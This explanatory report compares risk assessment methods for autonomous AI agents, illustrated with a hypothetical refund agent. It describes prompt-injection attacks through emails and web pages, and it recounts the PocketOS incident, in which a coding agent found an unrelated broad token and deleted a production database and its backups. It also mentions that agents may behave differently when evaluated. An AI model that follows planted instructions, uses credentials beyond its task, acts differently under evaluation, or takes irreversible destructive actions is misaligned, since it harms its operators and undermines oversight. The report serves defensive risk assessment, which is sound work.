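# Risk assessment methods for autonomous AI agents, compared with general AI risk frameworks and security standards

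## What does a risk assessment of an AI agent have to establish?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are software functions that act on other systems. An agent can search a database, run code, send an email or make a payment, and use the result of one action to choose the next, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. There is no consensus definition of an agent, so the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features instead, namely some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps.

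A risk assessment of an AI agent tries to establish what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and what would reduce the likelihood or the harm. Assessing a chatbot mostly means examining text, but the assessor of an agent also has to find out which actions it can take and which systems permit them. Practitioners regard this work as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work on AI security by importance. Permission frameworks for agents came third and a risk management framework for agents came tenth. The group is small, and several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell services in these areas, so the ranking is better evidence that practitioners see a gap than of how large the gap is.

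A shop's refund agent is the invented example used to illustrate the terms here and in the worked ratings later. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and addresses, issues refunds of up to 200 euros through an outside payment provider without approval, and then replies by email. It keeps memory within a session. Staff can see a log of its actions and can stop it.

### The parts of an agent

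*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists four components of a single agent. The language model interprets the input and chooses the next step. The instructions set out the agent's role and limits, which for the refund agent would include the shop's refund policy. The tools connect the model to other systems, here the order database, the payment provider and the mail server. The memory holds what the agent has already read and done.

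A risk assessment also has to cover the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to another system that the agent may act there. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) gives them equal standing with the agent's other components, modelling an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the agent runs and P the authority and privileges available to it. In this model, security risks arise when P exceeds the minimum that the task requires and the excess spreads through calls to the tools in T, particularly when untrusted input influences those calls. The notation is informal and yields no numerical result, but it shows that an assessor who tests only the language model leaves the tools, environment and privileges unexamined.

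This is why the same model can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another. Suppose the shop first uses its model only to draft replies, which staff check before sending. If the model misreads an order and promises a refund that the customer is not due, an employee can delete the promise. Once the shop connects the model to the payment provider, the same mistake can cause the refund to be paid. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,000 agent tools, traces a set of incidents to this kind of connection, where agents had tools for irreversible actions such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes deployment as the stage that ties an agent's capabilities to its authority to act. It argues that configuration can account for a large share of an agent's risk, but bases this on an illustrative deployment pattern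 rather than a measurement.

The model still matters because many agents run on the same few models. *How are AI agents used?* concludes that a fault in a widely used model affects every agent built on it.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

A capability is a kind of action that the agent can carry out by itself, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments. Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyze capabilities rather than tools, because tools don't match actions one to one and a list of controls for each tool would soon be out of date. Several search products enable the same action, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub enables many, from reading proposed changes to committing code.

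An agent's permissions are what its credentials and configuration allow it to reach and change. They are distinct from its abilities, but the two are easy to confuse because an agent that makes payments evidently has both the ability and the permission to make them. A 2026 incident at the software company PocketOS shows the difference.

A coding agent deleted a company's production database and the backups stored with it. PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, on what happened. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider, which took nine seconds. The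 deletion required a token, and the agent found one in an unrelated place. According to Crane's account in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company had created this token only to add and remove custom web domains, but it had what he called "blanket authority" over Railway's programming interface. Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that the interface ran the deletion immediately, although the same deletion in Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

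The capability in this story, sending requests to a programming interface, is ordinary for a coding agent. With a token that worked only for domains, the agent could have sent the same request, but Railway would have refused it. An assessor could therefore have listed the agent's capabilities correctly and still missed the danger. Asking what the token was for would not have revealed it either, because the token allowed more than its purpose required. It is safer to assume that an agent has the permissions of every credential it can find, whether or not anyone meant it to have them. A credential may also allow more than the agent's current tools can do, in which case the extra permissions go unused until someone adds a tool that can use them.

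The usual remedy in computer security is least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation and so may not need a broad web search tool. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a calendar bot that breaks the principle because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Least privilege limits how far a failure can spread, but it can't prevent failures within the access a task requires. For example, a refund agent must be able to issue refunds, so it can still issue one by mistake.

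An agent's autonomy level measures how much it does without a person's approval, which is separate from the range of actions it can take. IMDA illustrates the difference with two versions of a software engineering agent. The first can decide for itself which files to search and read to diagnose a fault, but it cannot write to files or reach external systems, so it has considerable autonomy and a small range of actions. The second can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step or the agent must follow a fixed procedure, so it has a larger range of actions and less autonomy. Which version is riskier depends on how carefully the person checks, which neither the autonomy level nor the range of actions shows.

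### From failure to residual risk

A failure mode is the way something goes wrong, and a hazard is the harmful result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The failure mode is manipulation from outside the agent, and the hazard is the loss of the logs. An agent might also delete logs with no attacker present, because it misread an instruction to tidy up, and the hazard would be the same.

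The difference affects the choice of remedy. Checking who made the request would stop the insider but not the misreading, while withholding write access to the logs guards against both. Khoo and colleagues treat the distinction as a heuristic for finding risks and warn against reading it as a rigid taxonomy. That seems right, since what one person calls a hazard, such as a leaked password, is often the start of the next failure.

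Prompt injection shapes much of the literature. In this attack, someone writes instructions into text that a language model will read. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same context and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attack is indirect when the text arrives in third-party content, such as a web page or a document. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker needs no access rights because the agent acts with its own. Security specialists call this pattern the confused deputy. Any customer who writes to the refund agent could attempt such an attack.

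IMDA uses the usual definition of risk as a function of the likelihood of a failure and the severity of its impact. In its framework, an agent's potential impact is greater if it has access to sensitive data, can modify records as well as read them, or can take actions that are hard to reverse. Failure is more likely if the agent has more autonomy or its tasks are more complex. IMDA lists access to external systems under both likelihood and impact, because attackers can use an outside connection to reach the agent and data can leak through it. The framework doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two assessors who agree on the facts about an agent can still rate its risk differently.

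Impact is usually easier to estimate than likelihood. The shop's agent cannot refund more than 200 euros at a time, so 50 wrongful refunds would cost at most 10,000 euros. There is no comparable way to calculate the chance that a cleverly written email will succeed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to assess an agent's security risks fully before deployment, and that some agents behave differently during evaluation. Likelihood estimates based on tests therefore need more caution than impact estimates based on an agent's permissions.

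A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the likelihood or the impact of a failure. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. An agent can still send a mistaken request, but the mistake can be reversed. Among controls, IMDA prefers limits that the system enforces to limits that exist only in the prompt. If the 200-euro ceiling were only a line in the refund agent's instructions, a persuasive email might get the model to ignore it, but a ceiling built into the refund tool would apply whatever the model concluded.

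Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. Khoo and colleagues expect it to be significant for agents even with several controls, given how quickly the field is changing. An assessor may rate the refund agent with or without counting controls such as its log and the staff's ability to stop it. Unless assessors state which they did, their ratings are hard to compare.

### Three kinds of document

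People who set out to assess an agent find a crowded shelf, and much confusion comes from comparing documents that do different jobs.

An agent-specific method assesses one agent and returns a rating or a list of risks. Khoo and colleagues' Agentic Risk and Capability framework (GovTech ARC, after the Singapore government agency where two of them work) produces a list. The Responsible AI Institute's method, which Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) describe in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, places an agent in one of three risk tiers and is called TrustX ARC here. Other methods, such as AURA and AIVSS, calculate a numerical score.

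A general framework describes how an organisation should manage the risks of any kind of AI, including who is responsible, which processes to run and what to document. Examples are the NIST AI RMF from the United States, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, though only the Act is law. Security standards and threat catalogues set out protections or known attacks. MITRE ATLAS, for instance, is a knowledge base of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, and readers have to judge which of them apply to a given agent.

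A shop could reasonably use all of these for one refund agent. It might follow ISO/IEC 42001 in deciding who signs off on the deployment, use TrustX ARC to find the agent's tier, and search a threat catalogue for what a hostile email could contain. Some documents share features of more than one type. IMDA's framework is written for organisations, like a general framework, but covers only agents. It also lists risk factors without computing a rating from them.

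Khoo and colleagues justify their method by arguing that the EU AI Act and the NIST framework set out principles without examining specific technical measures, while Liu and colleagues argue that general-purpose frameworks were not designed for agents. Anyone proposing a new method has a reason to find fault with existing ones. Part of the criticism is also misplaced, because a framework for running an organisation was never meant to rate a single agent.

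### What the assessment is for

A risk assessment is useful only if a decision depends on it. The most obvious decision is whether to deploy the agent. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), conventional risk management requires an assessment of each new activity before deployment, with the scope of the activity fully listed, but an agent with a broad remit has no such list. Many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise. The common workaround is to narrow the agent's possible actions until they fit a traditional assessment.

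The refund agent is narrow enough that a few lines can describe everything it is supposed to do, unlike a general-purpose "digital worker". For the general-purpose case, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* tentatively suggests approving each of the agent's plans instead of approving the agent, but concedes that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it accountable as they could an employee.

An assessment can also conclude that an agent should not be used. IMDA notes that conventional software with fixed rules is better for some tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations have to identify which tasks qualify, so the advice increases the need for assessment.

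If the answer is yes, the next decision is about controls. IMDA reports that Dayos, an enterprise automation company, introduced an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest-risk tier. For these, the agent proposes an action and the user confirms it without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The last 10%, which include security changes, are off limits to the agent.

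Dayos assessed each type of request rather than the agent as a whole. A single rating would have hidden the differences between requests that its controls depend on. The account comes from Dayos itself and reports licensing savings of $121,000 a year but no error rates, so it cannot show whether the company set the boundaries between tiers correctly.

The last decision is when to repeat the assessment. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only once, at initial deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits its access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend granting access and autonomy in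 stages, and using continuous evaluation to decide whether to extend or withdraw them.

Liu and colleagues call for a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tooling or deployment context change, and IMDA also calls for one when monitoring reveals anomalies. The shop would therefore need a new assessment if it raised the refund limit to 500 euros or let the agent keep its memory between sessions. It would also need one if the underlying model were replaced by a new version, even if the shop itself changed nothing. In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore has its development team watch for such model changes so that users of its report-drafting agents do not have to.

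## How does a list of an agent's capabilities become a list of risks?

GovTech ARC turns a description of an agent into a list of risks and controls. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* sets out four steps. Developers identify the agent's capabilities, rate the risks that a central register lists for each one, adopt or adapt controls for the risks that matter, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They use the ratings to decide which risks stay on the list and don't combine them into a score for the whole agent.

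Khoo and colleagues designed the method for organisations that run many agents, because they consider an in-depth custom assessment of each agent unsustainable. A central governance team maintains the register and checks the forms that developers fill in.

### Elements and capabilities

The method looks for risk in an agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. The design covers how several agents work together, which roles and access rights they have, and how well people can monitor and trace the agents' actions. Every agent has components and a design, so these add the same basic set of risks to every assessment, while capabilities vary from agent to agent.

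Khoo and colleagues list thirteen capabilities in three groups:

- **Cognitive:** planning, delegating tasks to other agents, and choosing among tools.
- **Interaction:** conversing in natural language, handling images, audio and video, sending official communications, making business transactions, searching the internet, operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, and calling other programming interfaces.
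- **Operational:** running code, managing files and data, and managing systems.

Some of these capabilities are narrower than their names suggest. Official communication means sending messages to outsiders on the organisation's behalf without human oversight. The refund agent has this one, but the earlier version that drafted replies for staff did not. Tool use requires a choice of tools, so an agent with only a search tool doesn't have it.

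Besides the mismatch between tools and actions, Khoo and colleagues give two reasons for assessing capabilities. An organisation can apply light controls to simple agents and strict ones to agents that can do more, and people without technical training understand the risks of an action, such as making a payment, more easily than those of a particular connector. The number of capabilities is a poor guide to risk without the ratings that follow, because an agent that can only make large payments may be more dangerous than one that can plan, search and converse. Khoo and colleagues call systems with more capabilities "inherently riskier", but they add that the impact of each capability matters.

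GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* defines a capability as an action together with the tool or resource that enables it, so an agent that has a terminal but no permission to execute commands lacks the capability to run code. Excessive permissions, like those of the PocketOS token, do not necessarily add capabilities. The register covers them under components and design, with entries for tools without proper access control and for overly permissive roles.

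### From failure mode to register entry

Each entry in the register combines an element, one of three failure modes and at least one hazard. The first failure mode is agent failure, where the agent performs poorly, unreliably or against its intended goals. The second is external manipulation, where an attacker makes the agent deviate from its intended behaviour. The third is tool or resource malfunction, where something the agent relies on breaks, is inadequate or comes under an attacker's control.

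The nine hazard categories divide into security and safety. The four security hazards concern data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access. For example, an agent managing files and data can fail by overwhelming a database with repeated queries, which is a hazard to the application and the infrastructure. The five safety hazards are illegal activities (including those involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons), discriminatory or hateful content, inappropriate content, harm to users, and misrepresentation.

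The four components, three parts of design and thirteen capabilities are each a possible source of risk, and there are 540 ways to combine one source with one failure mode and one hazard. Many of these combinations make no sense. Instructions, for example, cannot malfunction the way a tool can. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* contains 46 risks and 88 controls. Requiring evidence excludes speculation, but it also keeps a new kind of failure out of the register until someone has demonstrated it.

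The controls come in three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 controls as they stand and should adopt or meaningfully adapt Level 1 controls. Level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems. The levels aren't always consistent. Human approval for high-impact actions is a Level 1 control when the risk is an unreliable model, but human confirmation of high-impact or irreversible tool actions is a Level 0 control when the risk is choosing the wrong tool. For the refund agent, this difference could determine whether an employee has to confirm refunds.

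### Two hypothetical agents

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents. One of them, the Researcher, takes a user's question, searches the web and writes a report. Its capabilities are planning, natural language communication and internet search. Of the risks in the paper, 38 apply to this agent, and the team rates each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. A risk stays on the list only if it scores at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood. Ten remain, and the team must adopt or adapt the 17 controls that go with them. One of the ten is prompt injection from malicious websites, which scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood because attackers have already done it and need no access to the system.

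The Vibe Coder builds simple web applications for people who cannot program and deploys them to a staging environment. It has seven capabilities, including running code and managing systems. Khoo and colleagues count 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain at thresholds of 3 and 3. They attribute the longer list partly to the agent's riskier capabilities and partly to the lower threshold, which represents a more cautious company.

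These totals do not match the published register, which has 46 risks. That is fewer than the paper applies to the Vibe Coder alone, and the ten that remain for the Researcher include risks numbered 53 and 54. The paper's appendix rates the Researcher on 28 lines, with one risk appearing twice, and marks nine as relevant. The totals probably come from an earlier, longer register. Khoo and colleagues repeat them in the 2026 conference version, which replaces the appendices with a link to the website. The examples still explain the procedure, but they are weak evidence of how much it shortens a list.

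The individual ratings are more informative, and they raise two problems. The first concerns controls that already exist. The appendix gives the use of an untrusted or compromised model an impact of 3, which meets the threshold, but a likelihood of only 1, because the Researcher already uses verified models from trusted providers. The risk therefore drops off the list, and so does the requirement to keep using only such models, which the register prescribes as a Level 0 control for this risk.

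The second problem is that an impact rating can depend on permissions that nobody has checked. For the Vibe Coder, deleting files or databases has an impact rating of 3, on the grounds that the application never leaves staging. The PocketOS agent was also working in staging when it deleted a production database. The Vibe Coder's rating is reasonable only if its credentials cannot reach production.

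### The refund agent

The refund agent has six of the thirteen capabilities. It converses in natural language, sends official communications, makes business transactions, queries a database of orders, calls the payment provider's interface, and chooses among its tools. Planning is not included because the agent follows a fairly fixed procedure, though an assessor might add it. The register then gives 34 risks to consider, 18 from components and design and 16 from capabilities. The assessor can immediately rule out those about communication between agents, because the shop has only one agent.

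Under business transactions, the register lists leaked credentials and transactions outside the agent's approval limits. Neither entry covers the obvious failure, which is a refund of 150 euros, within the agent's limit, to a customer who isn't due one. The assessor would have to treat it as a case of an unreliable model or add a new entry. GovTech's guidance for developers allows additions and suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it.

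The shop can rate two risks with the scales in GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams*, treating euros and dollars as roughly equal. The first is an email with hidden instructions that make the agent pay wrongful refunds. The closest entry is prompt injection through malicious files or data. Its likelihood is 5 because the scale reserves that score for events that need only basic access, such as ordinary user input. The score reflects how easy the attack is to attempt, and the chance that the agent will follow the hidden instructions remains unknown.

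The impact depends on how quickly the staff notice the wrongful refunds. A loss below $10,000 scores 2 and a loss from $10,000 to $100,000 scores 3. At 200 euros each, 49 wrongful refunds give an impact of 2 and 51 give an impact of 3. GovTech Singapore's sample threshold for e-commerce is 3 on both scales, so the risk is listed only in the second case. A daily cap on refunds would justify the lower score if the shop records the cap as the reason for it.

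If the risk stays on the list, the shop has to interpret the controls carefully. One control for business transactions is to require explicit user confirmation before each one. The refund agent's user is the customer, who may be the attacker, so the confirmation would have to come from an employee. Another control fits better. It lets the agent propose refunds, but a separate program decides whether to execute them.

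The second risk is a leak of the key to the payment provider. The 200-euro ceiling is part of the refund tool, so a thief who used the key directly could ignore it. Suppose the key allows refunds on 300,000 euros of past orders. The impact is then 4, which covers losses from $100,000 to $1 million. A likelihood of 2 seems fair if the theft would require inside knowledge or a capable attacker. The e-commerce threshold removes this risk from the list.

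### What the threshold discards

The leaked key illustrates a general weakness of setting a minimum on both scales. The Researcher's thresholds drop a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 but keep one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4. Multiplying the scores would rank the dropped risk higher, at 15 against 12. None of the Researcher's published ratings has an impact above 4, so this case does not arise in the example.

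GovTech's website partly fixes the rule by offering sample thresholds for three kinds of organisation. Two of them keep very high-impact risks however unlikely they are. The table compares the results.

| Risk (impact, likelihood) | Researcher: 3 and 4 | Moderate, e.g. e-commerce: 3 and 3 | Conservative, e.g. finance: 3 and 3, or impact of at least 4 | Aggressive, e.g. start-ups: 4 and 3, or impact of 5 |
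|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | dropped | kept | kept | kept |
| 5, 2 | dropped | dropped | kept | kept |
| 4, 2 (leaked key) | dropped | dropped | kept | dropped |
| 3, 5 (hostile email, slow detection) | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| 2, 5 (hostile email, fast detection) | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |

In the samples, an aggressive start-up keeps a catastrophic but unlikely risk on its list, while a moderate online shop drops it, even though the shop is supposed to be more cautious. GovTech Singapore presents the thresholds as illustrations, so a shop can add the override itself. It probably should, because keeping one more severe risk on the list takes little extra work.

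The website is also unclear about whether the threshold is a minimum for each score or for their product. In its third example, an agentic fact checker, the threshold is written as 3*3, and risks that score higher are kept. A product threshold would keep a risk scoring 5 and 2 but drop one scoring 3 and 3, while a minimum of 3 on each scale would do the reverse. The six risks kept in the example score at least 4 on both scales, so they would pass under either rule.

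The length of the list is also a poor guide to how many kinds of attack the agent faces, because the register can list the same kind under several elements. The website rates 35 risks for the fact checker and keeps six, four of which are about prompt injection, through the model, the tools, the web and the data.

### Combinations of capabilities

The register covers capabilities one at a time. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between capabilities create further risks, which they leave to the assessment of residual risk. GovTech provides some questions for that step but no template, because the answers depend so much on the system.

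A customer could email the refund agent hidden instructions to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. This theft is possible only if the agent can read text from strangers, access personal data, and send messages out. The register has entries for injection through data and for exposure of sensitive data, and a careful assessor might think of the theft while rating either, but the method doesn't require the assessor to consider the two entries together.

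Two rules of thumb start from combinations of capabilities instead. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make such an agent send out the private data. Willison advises avoiding the combination altogether because no one can reliably stop a model from following planted instructions.

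Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stolen data to harmful actions. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously and must be supervised by a person or some other reliable check.

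The refund agent fails both tests. It reads strangers' emails, sees customers' orders and addresses, and can pay money and send replies. Under Meta's rule, the shop would have to add supervision or remove one of these properties. If it can verify who wrote an email, it could limit each session to that customer's orders, which would leave little worth stealing. Fixed reply templates would also help. The register already lists them as a Level 0 control, but for inaccurate promises in official communications. If the shop rated that risk below its threshold, it would leave out the templates and lose a good defence against data theft.

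These rules also miss some risks. Willison's rule concerns data theft, so it would pass an agent that had no private data but could be tricked into paying refunds. Willison criticised Meta's rule for a related gap, because an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without private data. Both rules cover prompt injection but not an agent's own mistakes or broken tools. They also give only a yes or no, so they treat an agent that can refund 200 euros the same as one that can refund 200,000.

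They are quick to apply, though, and they address a question that GovTech ARC leaves open. An assessor could check the trifecta straight after listing the capabilities, before using any threshold to remove risks. If the agent has few capabilities, the assessor could also do a more thorough check of every pair, since six capabilities make only 15 pairs, compared with 78 for all thirteen.

### Use in government

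GovTech developed the method for Singapore's public sector, with feedback from the digital ministry and the national cybersecurity agency, according to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* notes that IMDA's national framework refers readers to the method for sample controls.

There is less evidence that the method has been used in practice. GovTech colleagues built the fact checker, but the published assessment includes no results from its operation. GovTech Singapore's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) presents the method as the agency's answer to the risks of agents. It also describes trials of agents in policy research and cybersecurity, but names none that went through an assessment.

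The best report of the method in use concerns a tool that partly automates it. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web application in which a language model reads a description of an agent or its code, proposes a list of its capabilities, and suggests ratings with reasons. People then review and correct the proposals. In an internal pilot, governance and engineering staff tried the tool on real agents that GovTech was considering for deployment. They scored its usability at 4.8 out of 5 and its accuracy at 4.4, and all of them said it took less than half the time of a manual assessment.

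These opinions come from a small group inside the agency that built the tool, and the paper does not give the group's size. One participant reported that the tool had missed a capability. Missing a capability is more serious than misrating a risk by a point, because every risk attached only to that capability is left out of the assessment. For example, if a reviewer overlooked the refund agent's business transactions capability, the assessment would not include the leaked payment key. GovTech Singapore's *Comparison to other frameworks* acknowledges that the method still lacks a formal empirical evaluation and operational data from deployed systems.

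## How are autonomy, permissions and reach graded into risk tiers?

GovTech ARC gives an organisation a list of risks but no overall rating for the agent. Other methods grade an agent on a few properties, such as how independently it acts and what it can change, and use the grades to decide how much oversight it needs. This is quicker than working through a register of 46 risks, but the level of oversight then depends heavily on how the method combines the grades.

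### Levels of autonomy

Scales of automation predate AI agents, and Liu and colleagues trace them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For agents built on language models, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. It names five levels after the user's role.

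| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and requests changes, but may be unable to take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck and approves consequential actions | Devin, a coding agent |
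| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Feng and colleagues treat the autonomy level as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. They illustrate this with a hypothetical agent whose model, tools and environment stay fixed. At every level, the user asks it for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At L2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis themselves. At L4, the agent asks the user only to provide logins and confirm the report's format, and at L5 it just returns the finished report.

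The line between L4 and L5 depends on how carefully people approve the agent's actions. Feng and colleagues warn that users who lose interest may approve actions without thinking. For example, they conclude that an agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to one that needs a single simple approval to do so.

An agent's autonomy level is also hard to verify. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on test tasks without help, then gradually adding user involvement until it succeeds often enough. The least involvement that works determines the level. But an agent may need help because its designers made it ask, or because it isn't good enough to finish alone. An incompetent agent would get a low level even if nothing in its design made it wait for a person.

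The refund agent's level depends on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, who cannot approve or correct anything, while the staff can read the log and stop the agent. This arrangement makes the agent L5, the same level as The AI Scientist, although its job is far smaller. If the shop had the agent pass larger refunds to an employee for approval, L4 would fit better.

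Levels from different scales don't correspond either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, and "consultant" appears at level 2 of one, where the AI is the consultant, and at level 3 of another, where the user is. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale from A0, for an agent that only observes, to A4, for one that can delegate its authority to others. The refund agent would be A3, because it acts alone within fixed limits. This scale defines autonomy independently of permission, so an agent may have permission to take part in an action and still need a person's approval before the action goes ahead.

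### One axis or two

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business, starts from the same distinction. It uses "agency" for the range of actions an agent may take and "autonomy" for how freely it acts without a person. It then sorts agents into four scopes, which AWS illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings:

- In Scope 1 (no agency), the agent reads calendars and suggests times, and the user sets up the meeting.
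- In Scope 2 (prescribed agency), it sends the invitation once the user approves.
- In Scope 3 (supervised agency), the user asks for a meeting and the agent books it without checking back.
- In Scope 4 (full agency), it learns from the summary of a video call that six people agreed to meet, and books a time without anyone asking.

Agency and autonomy rise together, from none in Scope 1 to limited in Scope 2, high in Scope 3 and full in Scope 4. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, argues that one scale cannot measure both. His example is a fraud detection agent that examines millions of transactions a day without anyone starting it, but can only flag them for people to review. It belongs in Scope 1 because it is read-only and in Scope 4 because it starts its own work. Huang also objects to the label "no agency", since a read-only agent still chooses what to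 search for and can leak what it finds.

The objection is correct, and Huang's remedy is a grid with read-only, write-only and read/write access as rows and low, medium and high autonomy as columns. He scores each row and column from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two numbers. The fraud detection agent, which is read-only and highly autonomous, gets 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that can write but needs approval for every change gets 2 × 1 = 2, which puts it in a more lenient band. Yet Huang describes the fraud detection agent as the less risky of the two because it cannot change anything. Multiplying the scores combines access and autonomy into one number, which here reverses his own ranking.

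The refund agent reads orders and makes payments without approval, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum. Huang gives the same score to a security agent that can isolate networks and suspend accounts. If an employee had to approve each refund while replies still went out automatically, the refund agent's autonomy would be medium and its score 6. A lower refund limit would not change the score, because the grid measures whether an agent has write access, not how much damage it could do with that access.

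### Four grades multiplied

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) brings in the amount of damage. The alliance is an industry body, and it wrote the method largely with AI from outside vendors in mind. Assessors ask what the worst outcome would be if the system failed or someone misused it, and grade four dimensions:

- System criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system.
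- Autonomy is how far the system can decide and act without human approval.
- Access permissions are what the system can read, write, execute or delegate.
- Impact radius is the greatest plausible harm from a single adverse event.

The risk score is criticality × autonomy × permission × impact. Likelihood isn't a factor, on the grounds that threats change while the consequences of a failure stay much the same.

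The guidance on permissions is particularly good. It tells assessors to list every identity and token the system uses and work out what each can actually access. At PocketOS, an assessor following this guidance would have found that the token for web domains could also delete storage volumes, if they knew the token existed.

The scoring is inconsistent. The text specifies a five-point scale, but the printed scale runs from 1 to 3. In one worked example, an agent that can change access policies in a live system has grades of 3, 2, 3 and 3. The Cloud Security Alliance gives its score as 48, but the product of those grades is 54, and no four grades from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The dimensions also overlap. Impact radius is the harm possible given the system's permissions and autonomy, so a broad permission can raise two of the four grades.

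The method's lack of cut-offs is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a tier. Scores can run from 1 to 81, but the Cloud Security Alliance describes low, medium and high risk in words and examples without saying which scores belong to each level. The level determines how many of the alliance's more than 240 controls an organisation should apply, from a core subset for a low-risk system to nearly all of them for a high-risk one.

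One of the Cloud Security Alliance's medium-risk examples closely resembles the refund agent. It is a customer support chat for an online shop that issues refunds according to preset rules, and the Alliance reasons that a mistake would cost money but wouldn't endanger the business. The refund agent's criticality and autonomy are harder to grade. A system that affects customers and has a workable fallback has medium criticality, but assessors should raise the grade if the agent controls payments. Acting within policy limits means medium autonomy, but chaining tools and calling external interfaces means high autonomy. With a 2 for permissions and a 2 for impact, the refund agent scores from 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36, depending on whether its criticality and autonomy are graded medium (2) or high (3).

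Both changes the shop might consider can lower this score. Requiring approval for each refund supports a 2 for autonomy, because the method gives credit for extra approval of sensitive actions. A much lower refund limit might reduce the impact grade from 2 to 1, which would halve the product. But without cut-offs, the shop can't tell whether half the score means a lower risk level.

### The agent and the organisation around it

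All of these methods grade the agent, but a company that monitors its agents closely can run riskier ones than a company that doesn't. In June 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance, introduced a grid that compares an agent's risk with how closely the company monitors it. The grid appears in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes how it works.

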